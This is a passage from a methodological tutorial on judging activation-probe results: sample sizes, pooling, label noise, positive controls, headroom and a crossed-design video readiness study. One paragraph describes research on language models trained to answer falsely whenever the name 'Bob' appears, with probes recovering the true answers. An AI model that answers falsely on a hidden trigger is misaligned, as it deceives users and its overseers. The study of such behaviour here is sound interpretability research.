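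Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured such curves on Gemma-3-27B-IT, using 10 to 590 training conversations written by other language models. One set of probes detected high-stakes situations, another harmful replies, and a third whether a reply followed the user's instructions. Checkervarty summarised each curve in two ways:

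- The saturation point is the smallest training set after which no further doubling adds more than 0.01 to the AUC.
- The half-gain size is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its eventual improvement, according to a fitted curve.

The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following. When the training conversations covered the kinds of cases in the test data, the high-stakes probes stopped improving at 110 to 170 examples. Two of the four instruction-following probes were still improving at 590 examples.

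The kind of training data mattered as well as the amount. The instruction probes averaged an AUC of 0.71 with 590 examples when the models that wrote the conversations were given only the definition of the concept. Probes of the same design, trained on other examples from the test data sets, averaged 0.98. Some of that difference may come from cues peculiar to those data sets, but the representation clearly contained more information about the concept than the first probes had detected.

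Checkervarty thinks this is because a reply can fail to follow instructions in many ways, and learning to detect one helps little with the others. A probe trained on one kind of failure had an AUC of 0.80 on the rest, while a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation reached 0.98 on other kinds. So even when a learning curve is flat, training on different kinds of examples might still improve the probe.

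When positives are scarce, extra negatives can help. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes with 1 to 10 positives. Using 1,750 negatives instead of only as many negatives as positives raised the average AUC of the five best probe types by 0.045. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made no difference.

### Planning the size of a data set

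Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose choosing the size of a data set from a small pilot study that compares two set-ups, such as two probes or two networks. If their accuracies differ by g, the researcher uses a bound from learning theory to find how many training examples would bring each accuracy within g/2 of the best its probe could reach. The better set-up should then stay ahead. For a logistic regression on 768 activations, their figures work out to about

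384 / g²

training examples. A gap of 13 percentage points calls for about 22,000 examples, and a gap of 3.4 points for about 325,000.

The derivation contains a counting error. The probe has 769 weights, each with 2³² possible values, so the number of possible probes is 2³² raised to the power of 769. Zhu and colleagues multiply 2³² by 769 instead. The correct count would make the recommended training set more than 350 times larger, so the bound doesn't provide the guarantee they want.

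Their experiments suggest that researchers need far less data than even the mistaken formula gives. They drew repeated samples of test results and counted how often a significance test detected a difference between the two set-ups, aiming for 80%. A set of 1,024 training and 256 test examples was enough to detect the 13-point gap between the language model BERT and a deliberately damaged copy. They needed 16,384 training and 4,096 test examples to detect the gap of about 3 points between BERT and a much simpler way of representing words.

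Zhu and colleagues also compared a logistic regression with a small nonlinear probe on detecting swapped words. They couldn't distinguish the two probes' performance even with 16,384 test examples, and the formula gave recommended training set sizes of up to 7.8 million examples. They call a comparison "collapsed" when the two set-ups perform about equally well and more data won't create a difference. Researchers can find this out with little effort by repeating the pilot on fresh samples before they collect millions of examples.

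### A different token

A probe can also miss a signal because it reads the wrong part of the text. Suppose one token in a 100-token text reveals the label with a d-prime of 3, and the other 99 contribute only independent noise. A probe on the right token has an AUC of 0.98. Averaging the scores of all 100 tokens divides the signal by 100 but the noise by only 10, so d-prime falls to 0.3 and the AUC to 0.58. Taking the highest token score instead gives an AUC of about 0.80.

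Combining tokens in this way is called pooling. The research group EleutherAI compared several methods on two small Gemma models. Averaging over all tokens generally beat reading only the last token on one collection of data sets, which included news topics, product reviews and jailbreak prompts. On a second collection, reading only the last token worked better.

EleutherAI also tried attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. An attention probe computes a relevance score and a prediction for every token. It converts the relevance scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes the weighted average of the predictions. A probe with eight heads does this eight times in parallel, with separate weights, and adds up the results.

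A more general probe's low score doesn't prove that the signal is missing. On the first collection, eight-head attention probes mostly beat averaging, while single-head ones had mixed results. On the second, attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. An attention probe that puts all its weight on the last token is a last-token probe, so the attention probes could have matched the simpler ones everywhere, but training didn't always find the right weights. The training algorithm mattered too, since averaging probes did better with one optimiser than with another.

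The property may suggest which part of the text to probe. A security flaw, for example, usually sits in a few lines of code. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), the best probe for each of five models used the highest score in the text or in a 16-token window. Reporting the best of several pooling methods inflates the score, just as reporting the best layer does.

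### Probes trained on separate halves

Some of an accurate probe's mistakes may be correct readings of the network's own mistakes. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B read transcripts of login sessions in which three failed attempts lock the account. The transcripts never state that the account is locked, so the model has to count. A linear probe identified which of six states the session was in 88.6% of the time. But in cases where the order of events mattered, the probe could not tell two failures from a locked account (50.8% accuracy).

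The model might have kept a wrong count, or no count at all, in which case the probe was guessing. To find out, the experimenter trained two new probes on separate halves of the training data and compared their answers on the examples that the first probe had got wrong. If the model had kept a definite but wrong count, both new probes should have read the same one. They agreed on only 34% of these examples, which suggests guessing. The first probe's confidence did not indicate guessing, since it was 79% to 93% on its mistakes.

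Disagreement is only informative if each half is large enough to train a good probe. Agreement can also mislead, because both probes may rely on the same irrelevant cue. In the login experiment, the first probe identified two failures 82% of the time right after the second failed attempt, but only 10% of the time after five to eight uneventful turns, when it mostly predicted "locked". Random guessing wouldn't drift like this, so the probe was probably responding partly to how long ago the last attempt was.

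For a weak probe on a binary task, the correlation between the two half-probes' scores within each class is more useful. Call this correlation r, and suppose each half-probe has a d-prime of d. Under the assumptions behind the table of training sizes, the best direction then has a d-prime of about d/√r. For example, suppose both half-probes have an AUC of 0.58. If r is 0.9, the best direction would also have an AUC of about 0.58, so the signal is weak. If r is 0.1, its AUC would be about 0.74, so more training data should help. Real activations don't meet these assumptions exactly, so the formula gives only a rough estimate.

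### Wrong labels

If some test labels are wrong, even a perfect probe can't score 1. Suppose that a fraction α of the examples labelled positive are really negative, that a fraction β of those labelled negative are really positive, and that the errors are otherwise random. Pick one example with each label. There are three possibilities:

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − α)(1 − β). The example labelled positive scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUC.
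- Both labels are wrong, with probability αβ. The example labelled positive then scores higher with probability 1 − true AUC.
- One label is wrong. Both examples really belong to the same class, so either is equally likely to score higher.

Adding these up and subtracting 0.5 gives

observed AUC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5)

If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, a probe with a true AUC of 0.80 scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.68, and a perfect probe scores 0.80. The same formula holds for balanced accuracy.

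The formula can also show that label errors don't explain a weak score. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, an observed AUC of 0.58 corresponds to a true AUC of only 0.63. For the true AUC to be 0.90, 40% would have to be wrong. A researcher can estimate α and β by carefully rechecking a random sample of each class.

Labeling errors are often not random. If annotators mislabel mostly borderline examples, the AUC falls by less than the formula predicts. If they rely on a keyword, a probe can learn the keyword and score well against the wrong labels. Random errors in the training labels do not lower the highest AUC the probe can reach, but they shrink the difference between the class averages. With 20% of the labels wrong, the probe needs about 2.8 times as many training examples (1/0.6²).

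Correct labels can have a similar effect if many of the texts contain no evidence of the labelled attribute. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probed six language models for demographic attributes such as gender. When every sentence contained a marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000. When only 30% of sentences did and the rest had random labels, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73.

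The highest possible AUC in the second case is 0.755. A perfect probe scores the unmarked sentences between the two marked groups, so it orders every pair correctly except those in which both sentences are unmarked. These make up 0.7², or 49%, of pairs, and the probe gets half of them right by chance, so the AUC is 1 − 0.49/2. Even a more flexible probe can't beat this, because the unmarked sentences carry no information about their labels.

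### Positive controls and detection floors

A positive control is a case in which the signal is known to be present. If a procedure fails to find the signal there, its failure elsewhere is little evidence that the signal is absent. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether language models can report changes that researchers make to their activations. Its positive control is a model trained to make such reports. That model reported a change in all 100 trials that had one and in none of 100 sham trials, so the procedure can detect this ability when a model has it.

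A positive control can succeed for the wrong reason. Researchers who try to decode imagined speech from EEG often check their method on speech spoken aloud. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *How large an effect would we have seen?*, examined this control in recordings of ten people saying or imagining four Spanish words. For spoken words, a small neural network, EEGNet, had an accuracy of 42.3% with all 128 scalp electrodes, where chance was 25%. With just two electrodes next to the lips, its accuracy was 74.3%. In the frequency bands between 8 and 30 Hz, where speech-related activity in the motor cortex should appear, its accuracy was only 26% to 27%. The network was mostly decoding muscle movements, so its success on spoken words did not show that it could decode speech from the brain.

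Adeika and Osuagwu then measured how large a brain signal had to be for each decoder to detect it. They weakened the natural 8–30 Hz rhythm in the real recordings of imagined speech by a known amount, in a pattern that depended on the word. A decoder passed if its average accuracy reached the threshold for one person (30.3%), at least eight of the ten people reached that threshold individually, and a test across the group was significant. A decoder's detection floor is the smallest effect at which it passes. The table gives the accuracy of two decoders, EEGNet and a logistic regression on the strength of the rhythms.

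| Peak reduction in the rhythm | Logistic regression, trained on the same person | EEGNet, trained on the same person | EEGNet, trained on the other nine people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 24.3% | 24.4% |
| 0.54 µV | 57.8% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
| 2.16 µV | 93.0% | 25.8% | 66.2% |
| 4.31 µV | 98.1% | 28.8% | 77.2% |

The logistic regression passed with effects of 0.54 µV or larger. EEGNet, trained on data from the same person, never passed, even with an effect eight times as large. This is partly because EEGNet averages the signal over time, and the average of an oscillation is close to zero however strong the oscillation is. It also had too little data. When trained on about 2,000 trials from other people instead of 180 from the same person, it passed with effects of 2.16 µV or larger.

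A detection floor applies only to the kind of effect the researchers injected. Neither the logistic regression nor a decoder based on correlations between electrodes detected differences in the timing of the rhythms at any size tested. Adeika and Osuagwu conclude that researchers who report a null result should name both the decoder and the type of effect the result rules out.

The same method works for probes. The researcher assigns class labels at random, picks a random direction, then adds a small vector along it to the representations of one class and subtracts it from those of the other. Repeating the whole procedure with larger and larger vectors shows how large the difference must be for the probe to find it in, say, 80% of runs. This floor applies only to linear signals, so a signal like the country code in the puzzle needs a separate test that injects a signal of that kind.

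A positive control can also show that a measurement doesn't work at a particular position. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how much directions in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct overlapped with a set of directions for moral concepts. Moral directions left out of the set should have had higher overlaps than almost all random directions. At the last token before the model's answer, however, their overlaps were 0.40 to 0.47, while 5% of random directions had overlaps above 0.557. A low overlap at that token is therefore no evidence that a direction is unrelated to morality.

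### The share of headroom recovered

The distance between a baseline and the ceiling is called headroom. A probe's share of it is

(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

If the highest achievable AUC is 0.90, a probe that scores 0.62 covers 30% of the gap between chance (0.50) and that ceiling (0.12/0.40). If a text-only classifier already scores 0.58, the probe covers only 12.5% of the gap between that classifier and the ceiling (0.04/0.32).

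Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used this measure on models they had trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions without Bob and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The best method averaged an AUC of 0.79 for the true answers. The baseline, a probe that had learned Bob's wrong answers, scored 0.53, and the ceiling, a probe trained on correct answers in prompts without Bob, scored 0.87. The method therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling.

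The share becomes meaningless when the baseline and ceiling are close together. On one of their data sets, about book authors, both were 0.64 after rounding, and the shares for different methods ranged from −23.8 to 5.4. An error of 0.03 in the probe's AUC changes the share by 9 percentage points if the gap between baseline and ceiling is 0.32, but by 150 points if the gap is 0.02. The original scores should always appear next to the share.

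A ceiling based on the error rate of the labels or on people who read the text measures how well someone could predict the label, not what the representation contains. Headroom below such a ceiling is therefore not evidence of a hidden signal, and a probe that recovers 30% of it may have found all the signal in the representation. Checkervarty's ceiling of 0.98 is stronger evidence of a hidden signal, because it came from probes on the same representations.

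### What a null result rules out

A probe's failure to beat chance is evidence of no signal only if the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. Suppose an AUC of 0.60 would matter and the probe scores 0.52. On a balanced test set of 100 items, the 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.63, so the result is inconclusive. On 2,000 items, it runs from about 0.49 to 0.55, which rules out an AUC of 0.60 for this trained probe. To extend that conclusion to the representation, the researcher also needs a detection floor low enough to show that the procedure would have found such a signal.

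Researchers sometimes report the minimum detectable effect instead, which is the effect that a study of that size would detect 80% of the time. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests warnings that help AI agents recover from failed tool calls. It lists six comparisons with no significant difference, with minimum detectable effects of 17 to 23 percentage points, and cautions that these results do not show equivalence.

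The warning is too pessimistic for at least two of the comparisons. Agents completed 2.6 percentage points more tasks when they always had to verify their results, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 7.9. This interval excludes a gain of 10 points, even though the listed minimum detectable effect is 19. An interval that narrow implies a minimum detectable effect of about 7.5 points. The listed figure was probably calculated without accounting for the use of the same tasks in both conditions, which makes the estimated difference more precise. In the other comparison, the interval runs from −5.3 to 5.3 points, while the listed minimum detectable effect is 17.

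## How can a modest score be shown to be a real signal?

A probe with an AUC of 0.73 gets about a third of a balanced test set wrong, if its scores are normally distributed. That AUC can still be good evidence of a signal when the other explanations all predict an AUC of 0.5. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) designed an experiment that meets this condition in *Have I Seen Enough?*, which studies video-language models, models that answer written questions about videos.

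### A probe for whether the evidence has arrived

A model watching a live stream may get a question before the event that answers it. If someone asks which object a person will pick up, the model can guess from the scene, often confidently, before the hand moves. Ben-Ami and colleagues asked whether the model's representation shows that the necessary evidence has arrived, a condition they call readiness.

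The labels come from data sets that mark when the evidence for each question appears, so they don't depend on how the model answers. In the main format, the model sees 32 frames from a 16-second window. A window is labeled ready if it covers all of the marked evidence and not ready if it covers none. Windows that cover only part of it were left out.

The probe was a logistic regression on the representation of the last prompt token, just before the model answers. The main model was Qwen3-VL-8B. The team chose the layer by nested cross-validation and kept all examples from the same video in one fold.

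### Two questions crossed with two windows

A ready window might differ from a not-ready one in brightness, movement or position in the video, and a probe could detect any of these. To prevent this, the team took two questions about the same video whose evidence appears at different times. They cut one window around the evidence for each question and put both questions to both windows:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
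|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | Ready | Not ready |
| Window 2 | Not ready | Ready |

They built 1,208 of these sets from NExT-GQA, a collection of questions about everyday videos.

Every window appears once as a ready example and once as a not-ready example. Any score computed only from the pixels or the time is the same in both cases, so the ready and not-ready examples have identical lists of scores. A random score from one list is as likely to be above a random score from the other as below it, and ties count as half, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. Each question also appears once under each label, so a classifier that sees only the question must have an AUC of 0.5 too.

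The argument works only if the same probe scores both copies of a window, so both copies have to be in the same fold. In an experiment with artificial objects, the team's folds separated the copies, and a probe on the raw image features scored 0.069. Yen's probe fell below chance for a similar reason, since its training data contained near-copies with opposite labels.

On the crossed sets, the readiness probe had an AUC of 0.727 (95% interval 0.710 to 0.745). In 66.1% of 2,404 pairs that shared a window and differed only in the question, the probe gave the higher score to the question whose evidence was visible, compared with 50% by chance.

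Some questions may score high whatever the video shows. To cancel such preferences, the team computed

[s(W₁, q₁) − s(W₁, q₂)] − [s(W₂, q₁) − s(W₂, q₂)]

for each set, where s(W, q) is the probe's score for window W and question q. If the score were just a sum of one part that depends on the window and another that depends on the question, the result would always be zero. It was positive in 945 of the 1,196 sets that remained after a check for blank frames, or 79%.

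The figure of 66.1% is lower than the AUC would suggest. Two questions about the same window share any effect the window has on the score, so comparing them should be easier than comparing random examples. The two figures may come from differently fitted probes, since the paper gives AUCs of 0.733 and 0.679 for another set of NExT-GQA examples, depending on the estimator. Both figures are far above chance. The question with visible evidence also scored higher in 65.4% of pairs with a second model, InternVL3.5-8B, and in 70.7% with a different set of annotations. However, the two models agreed only weakly on which pairs came out right, with a correlation of about 0.2 between their score differences.

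### Shuffled labels, confidence and a clock

When the team shuffled the labels within groups and retrained the probe, its AUC on the crossed sets was 0.498. On a data set that combines four video sources, the shuffled-label AUC was higher, at 0.578, because the share of ready examples ranged from 57% to 90% between sources and a probe can recognise the source. The real probe's AUC of 0.827 on that data set should therefore be compared with 0.578 rather than 0.5.

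The model's confidence in its answer predicted readiness with an AUC of 0.588 on the crossed sets. To check whether the probe was only detecting confidence, the team sorted 4,800 windows from kitchen videos into six bins by confidence. Within the bins, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.688 to 0.757, so confidence cannot account for most of the signal.

Another of their checks is less convincing. They used a regression to subtract the effect of confidence from the probe's score, and the probe's AUC never changed by more than 0.0002. In one experiment, confidence had an AUC of 0.845 and the probe had 0.992. Two scores that both follow the label so closely should be correlated, so removing the effect of confidence should have changed the probe's AUC by more than that. The subtraction may not have worked as intended.

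Elapsed time was a more serious confound in Oops!, a collection of videos in which something goes wrong. When all the not-ready windows came from before the mishap, a baseline using only elapsed time had an AUC of 0.950, higher than the probes on all seven models, which scored between 0.790 and 0.941. When the not-ready windows came from both before and after the mishap, the baseline's AUC fell to 0.527, while the probes still scored between 0.733 and 0.905. A probe that tracked only time would have fallen with the baseline, but the probe on Qwen3-VL-8B lost 0.045, about a tenth of what the baseline lost.

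A clock that only distinguishes early from late could miss a tendency for ready windows to fall in the middle of a video. The crossed sets rule out timing as an explanation for the score, because every function of time scores 0.5 on them.

### Wrong answers and imperfect labels

On the kitchen videos, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 53.5% of the questions correctly. The probe distinguished ready from not-ready windows with an AUC of 0.722 among its wrong answers and 0.753 among its correct ones, so the probe was not merely predicting whether the answer would be right. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for text. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe on its last layer found the right one 73.9% of the time, where chance was about 2%.

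However, the readiness score reflects more than readiness. The paper reports that it also separated correct from wrong answers when readiness was held constant, with AUCs of 0.737 for ready windows and 0.726 for not-ready ones.

Imperfect labels probably lowered the probe's scores. The marked evidence shows where an answer is visible, but a viewer may be able to infer the answer earlier. The team asked people to judge 900 screens from three data sets. Each screen showed exactly the frames that the model had received. The human judgments disagreed with the labels on 24% to 30% of the screens. The probe's AUC was 0.671 to 0.791 against the original labels and 0.871 to 0.944 against the human judgments.

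### A good ranking with an unusable threshold

The team also trained a probe on one video collection and applied it unchanged to OVO-Bench, a benchmark with different videos and its own definition of readiness. The AUC was 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself. An uninformative probe would score 0.5, so the transferred probe kept 75% of the improvement over chance (0.248/0.332). The paper reports about 90%, which is the ratio of the full AUCs.

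The probe's original threshold did not work on the new videos. Only 13% of the windows were ready, but the probe classified 99.3% of all windows as ready, so its accuracy was 13.8%. The team then chose a new threshold using labelled examples from eight of the new videos, without changing the probe's weights. Accuracy on the remaining videos rose to 86.5%.

The accuracy with the new threshold is less impressive than it seems, because always answering "not ready" scores 86.9%. Even the best possible threshold scored only 86.8%. The new threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but accuracy could not show what the probe had detected. On balanced test sets, choosing a new threshold from eight videos slightly lowered accuracy.

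Ranking windows by readiness score was useful without a threshold. In one application to the Oops! videos, the model answered at several points, and the system kept the answer from the window with the highest score. That answer was correct 67.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% when the system chose by confidence and 48.7% when it always took the last answer.

### Does the model use the signal?

None of these comparisons shows that the model uses readiness to decide whether to answer. Many of the prompts included the option "not enough evidence yet", but Qwen3-VL-8B rarely chose it. On NExT-GQA, it chose that option for 9.7% of the not-ready examples and 3.8% of the ready ones.

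A gap between what a probe can read and what a model reports may depend on the set-up. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a change into a model's activations and asked the model to locate it. At one setting, a probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%, but the model was right 89.6% of the time at a setting chosen to suit it.

Ben-Ami and colleagues also edited the model's representations. They took the differences between the representations of matched ready and not-ready windows, found the 32 directions that best summarise these differences, and shifted not-ready examples along them. The model switched from "not enough evidence yet" to an answer in 101 cases, compared with three for an equally large control edit. In InternVL3.5-8B, it switched in 91 cases, compared with seven for the control. The directions can therefore influence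 whether the model answers.

Removing the same directions had an effect no more specific than that of a control edit. So the team showed that adding the signal is enough to change behaviour, but not that the model needs it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information. A researcher can look for other copies of it by training a new probe after the deletion.

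An intervention can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (*Pretty Linear Liars*, 2026) probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. They fitted two linear probes, one with no penalty on large weights and one with a penalty (ridge regression). To test a probe's direction, they replaced one person's position along it with another's and checked whether the model's answer moved towards the second person's decade.

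| Probe | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 |

The probe without a penalty read the birth year better, but swapping along its direction did no more than leaving the model alone, which also gave an error of 13.7. The formula for the weights explains why this can happen. If we describe the representations by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

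covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. With no penalty, a direction along which the activations barely vary can get a huge weight from a tiny accidental covariance. Emneby and colleagues scored the probes on the same 8,000 prompts that they had used for training, so with 4,096 weights, some of the first probe's apparent advantage must be overfitting. But they found the same pattern in a toy model whose data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, where sampling noise can't be the cause.

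Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing with steering, which adds a direction to a representation to change the model's output. They tested directions ranging from one that adjusts for how activations vary within each class to the plain difference between the class averages. To compare them fairly, they set each direction's strength so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text.

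The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but for truthfulness, steering along a direction close to the best probe moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference between averages. In a sweep over layers, models and two concepts, steering worked better along directions closer to that difference in 59 of 60 combinations. The size of the disadvantage varied, and for sentiment the best probe steered about as well as the difference between averages.

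Sadeghi and Becker tested only three models and measured changes in answer probabilities, not accuracy. Their results still give a reason not to treat a failed intervention along a probe's weights as proof that the model ignores the information. Ben-Ami and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences between matched examples instead of the probe's weights.

### Judging a weaker result

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers and tests them all on 400 balanced items. The probe at the best layer has an accuracy of 56% and an AUC of 0.59. A classifier that sees only the text has an AUC of 0.57.

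Start with luck. An accuracy of 56% means 224 right answers, and the formulas for a single layer give these p-values:

| | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 56% | 0.59 |
| Standard error without a signal | 2.5 points | 0.029 |
| p-value for one layer | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| After Bonferroni correction for 32 layers | 0.30 | 0.03 |

After the correction, the AUC passes a 5% test but the accuracy doesn't. This can happen because AUC is the more sensitive statistic when scores are roughly normal. But the researcher has to choose the statistic before seeing the results. Picking AUC because it gave the lower p-value adds another comparison, and correcting for that doubles the p-value from 0.03 to 0.06, which fails the test. Bonferroni is too strict, though, if neighbouring layers give similar scores, so a permutation test that repeats the search for each permutation would be better.

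These p-values are also valid only if the 400 items are independent. If the test set consists of 100 statements in four paraphrases each, and the correlation within a statement is 0.5, the items provide only as much information as 160 independent ones. The p-value for the AUC is then about 0.02 for one layer and 0.8 after correction, so the AUC is no longer evidence of a signal.

An AUC of 0.59 corresponds to an effect size (d-prime) of about 0.32. With normally distributed scores and a good threshold, this would give an accuracy of 56%. The researcher found the same accuracy, so a bad threshold isn't making the signal look weaker than it is. The 95% interval is 0.53 to 0.65 for the AUC and 0.12 to 0.53 for d-prime. It doesn't account for the choice of layer, a limitation that *PRISM* (2026) points out for its own intervals. The true AUC at the chosen layer is probably below 0.59, because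 the researcher chose the layer for its high score.

The comparison with the text classifier is the weakest part of the result. If the sampling errors of the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5, the gap of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.028 and a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.08. The probe therefore might or might not add useful information to the text. Searching for the best layer also favours the probe, since the best of 32 independent layers with no signal would have an average AUC of 0.56.

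To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02 in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the researcher would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.32 / 0.02² ≈ 6,300

items. The 0.32 is the variance of the gap multiplied by the number of items. It depends heavily on the correlation, and with a correlation of 0.8 about 2,500 items would be enough. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated the numbers for medical tests with a baseline AUC of 0.80. A gap of 0.02 required between 909 and 3,709 people in each group, depending on the correlation and the type of data. With the actual scores, the researcher doesn't have to guess the correlation, because a paired bootstrap, available in the software package *pROC*, gives the standard error of the gap directly.

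It may be easier to test whether adding the probe improves the text classifier. If the errors of the two scores were independent within each class, the best combination would have a d-prime of √(0.32² + 0.25²) = 0.41 and an AUC of 0.61. That AUC is 0.04 higher than the text classifier's alone, a difference that a test with about 1,100 items could detect.

This test needs a well-trained baseline. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict an image classifier's errors. They generated labels that depended only on the classifier's confidence, so no other internal signal could add information. Yet adding such signals to a small nonlinear probe appeared to help in 308 of 600 tests (51.3%). The researchers had used accuracy to decide when to stop training but compared the probes by the quality of their probabilities, so the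 baseline stopped training too early and did worse than it should have. When they used the quality of the probabilities for both purposes, the false gains disappeared, but the comparison was too insensitive to detect a weak signal that they had planted.

If the items are independent and the researcher chose AUC in advance, the best of the 32 layers contains a weak linear signal for the label that luck is unlikely to explain. The data do not show that this signal contains information beyond what is in the text, or that the model uses it.

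The most useful next step would be to test the probe on new items, with its layer, weights and threshold fixed. If its true AUC is 0.59, it has a 93% chance of passing a 400-item test at the 5% level. If its true AUC is 0.56, the chance is only 67%, so a larger test would be safer.

### What to report

A paper that presents such a result should contain:

- where the labels come from, the base rate, and an estimate of how many labels are wrong
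- the numbers of training and test items, which items belong together, and how the researcher kept related items on the same side of the split
- every layer, token position, probe type and penalty that the researcher tried, the scores at all layers, and the data used to choose among them
- the accuracy with its threshold and where that threshold came from, and the AUC, each with an interval that resamples whole groups of related items
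- a p-value from a test that repeats the entire search, with the number of shuffles and the statistic chosen in advance
- an effect size that suits the intended use, such as d-prime, or the share of positives caught at a stated false positive rate
- the scores of the strongest text-only classifier and of the model's own confidence, tuned as carefully as the probe, with a paired interval for each gap
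- results on examples that separate the property from its likely confounds, such as the crossed questions and windows
- a claim no stronger than the test, so that "the model uses this information" appears only alongside an intervention and its control
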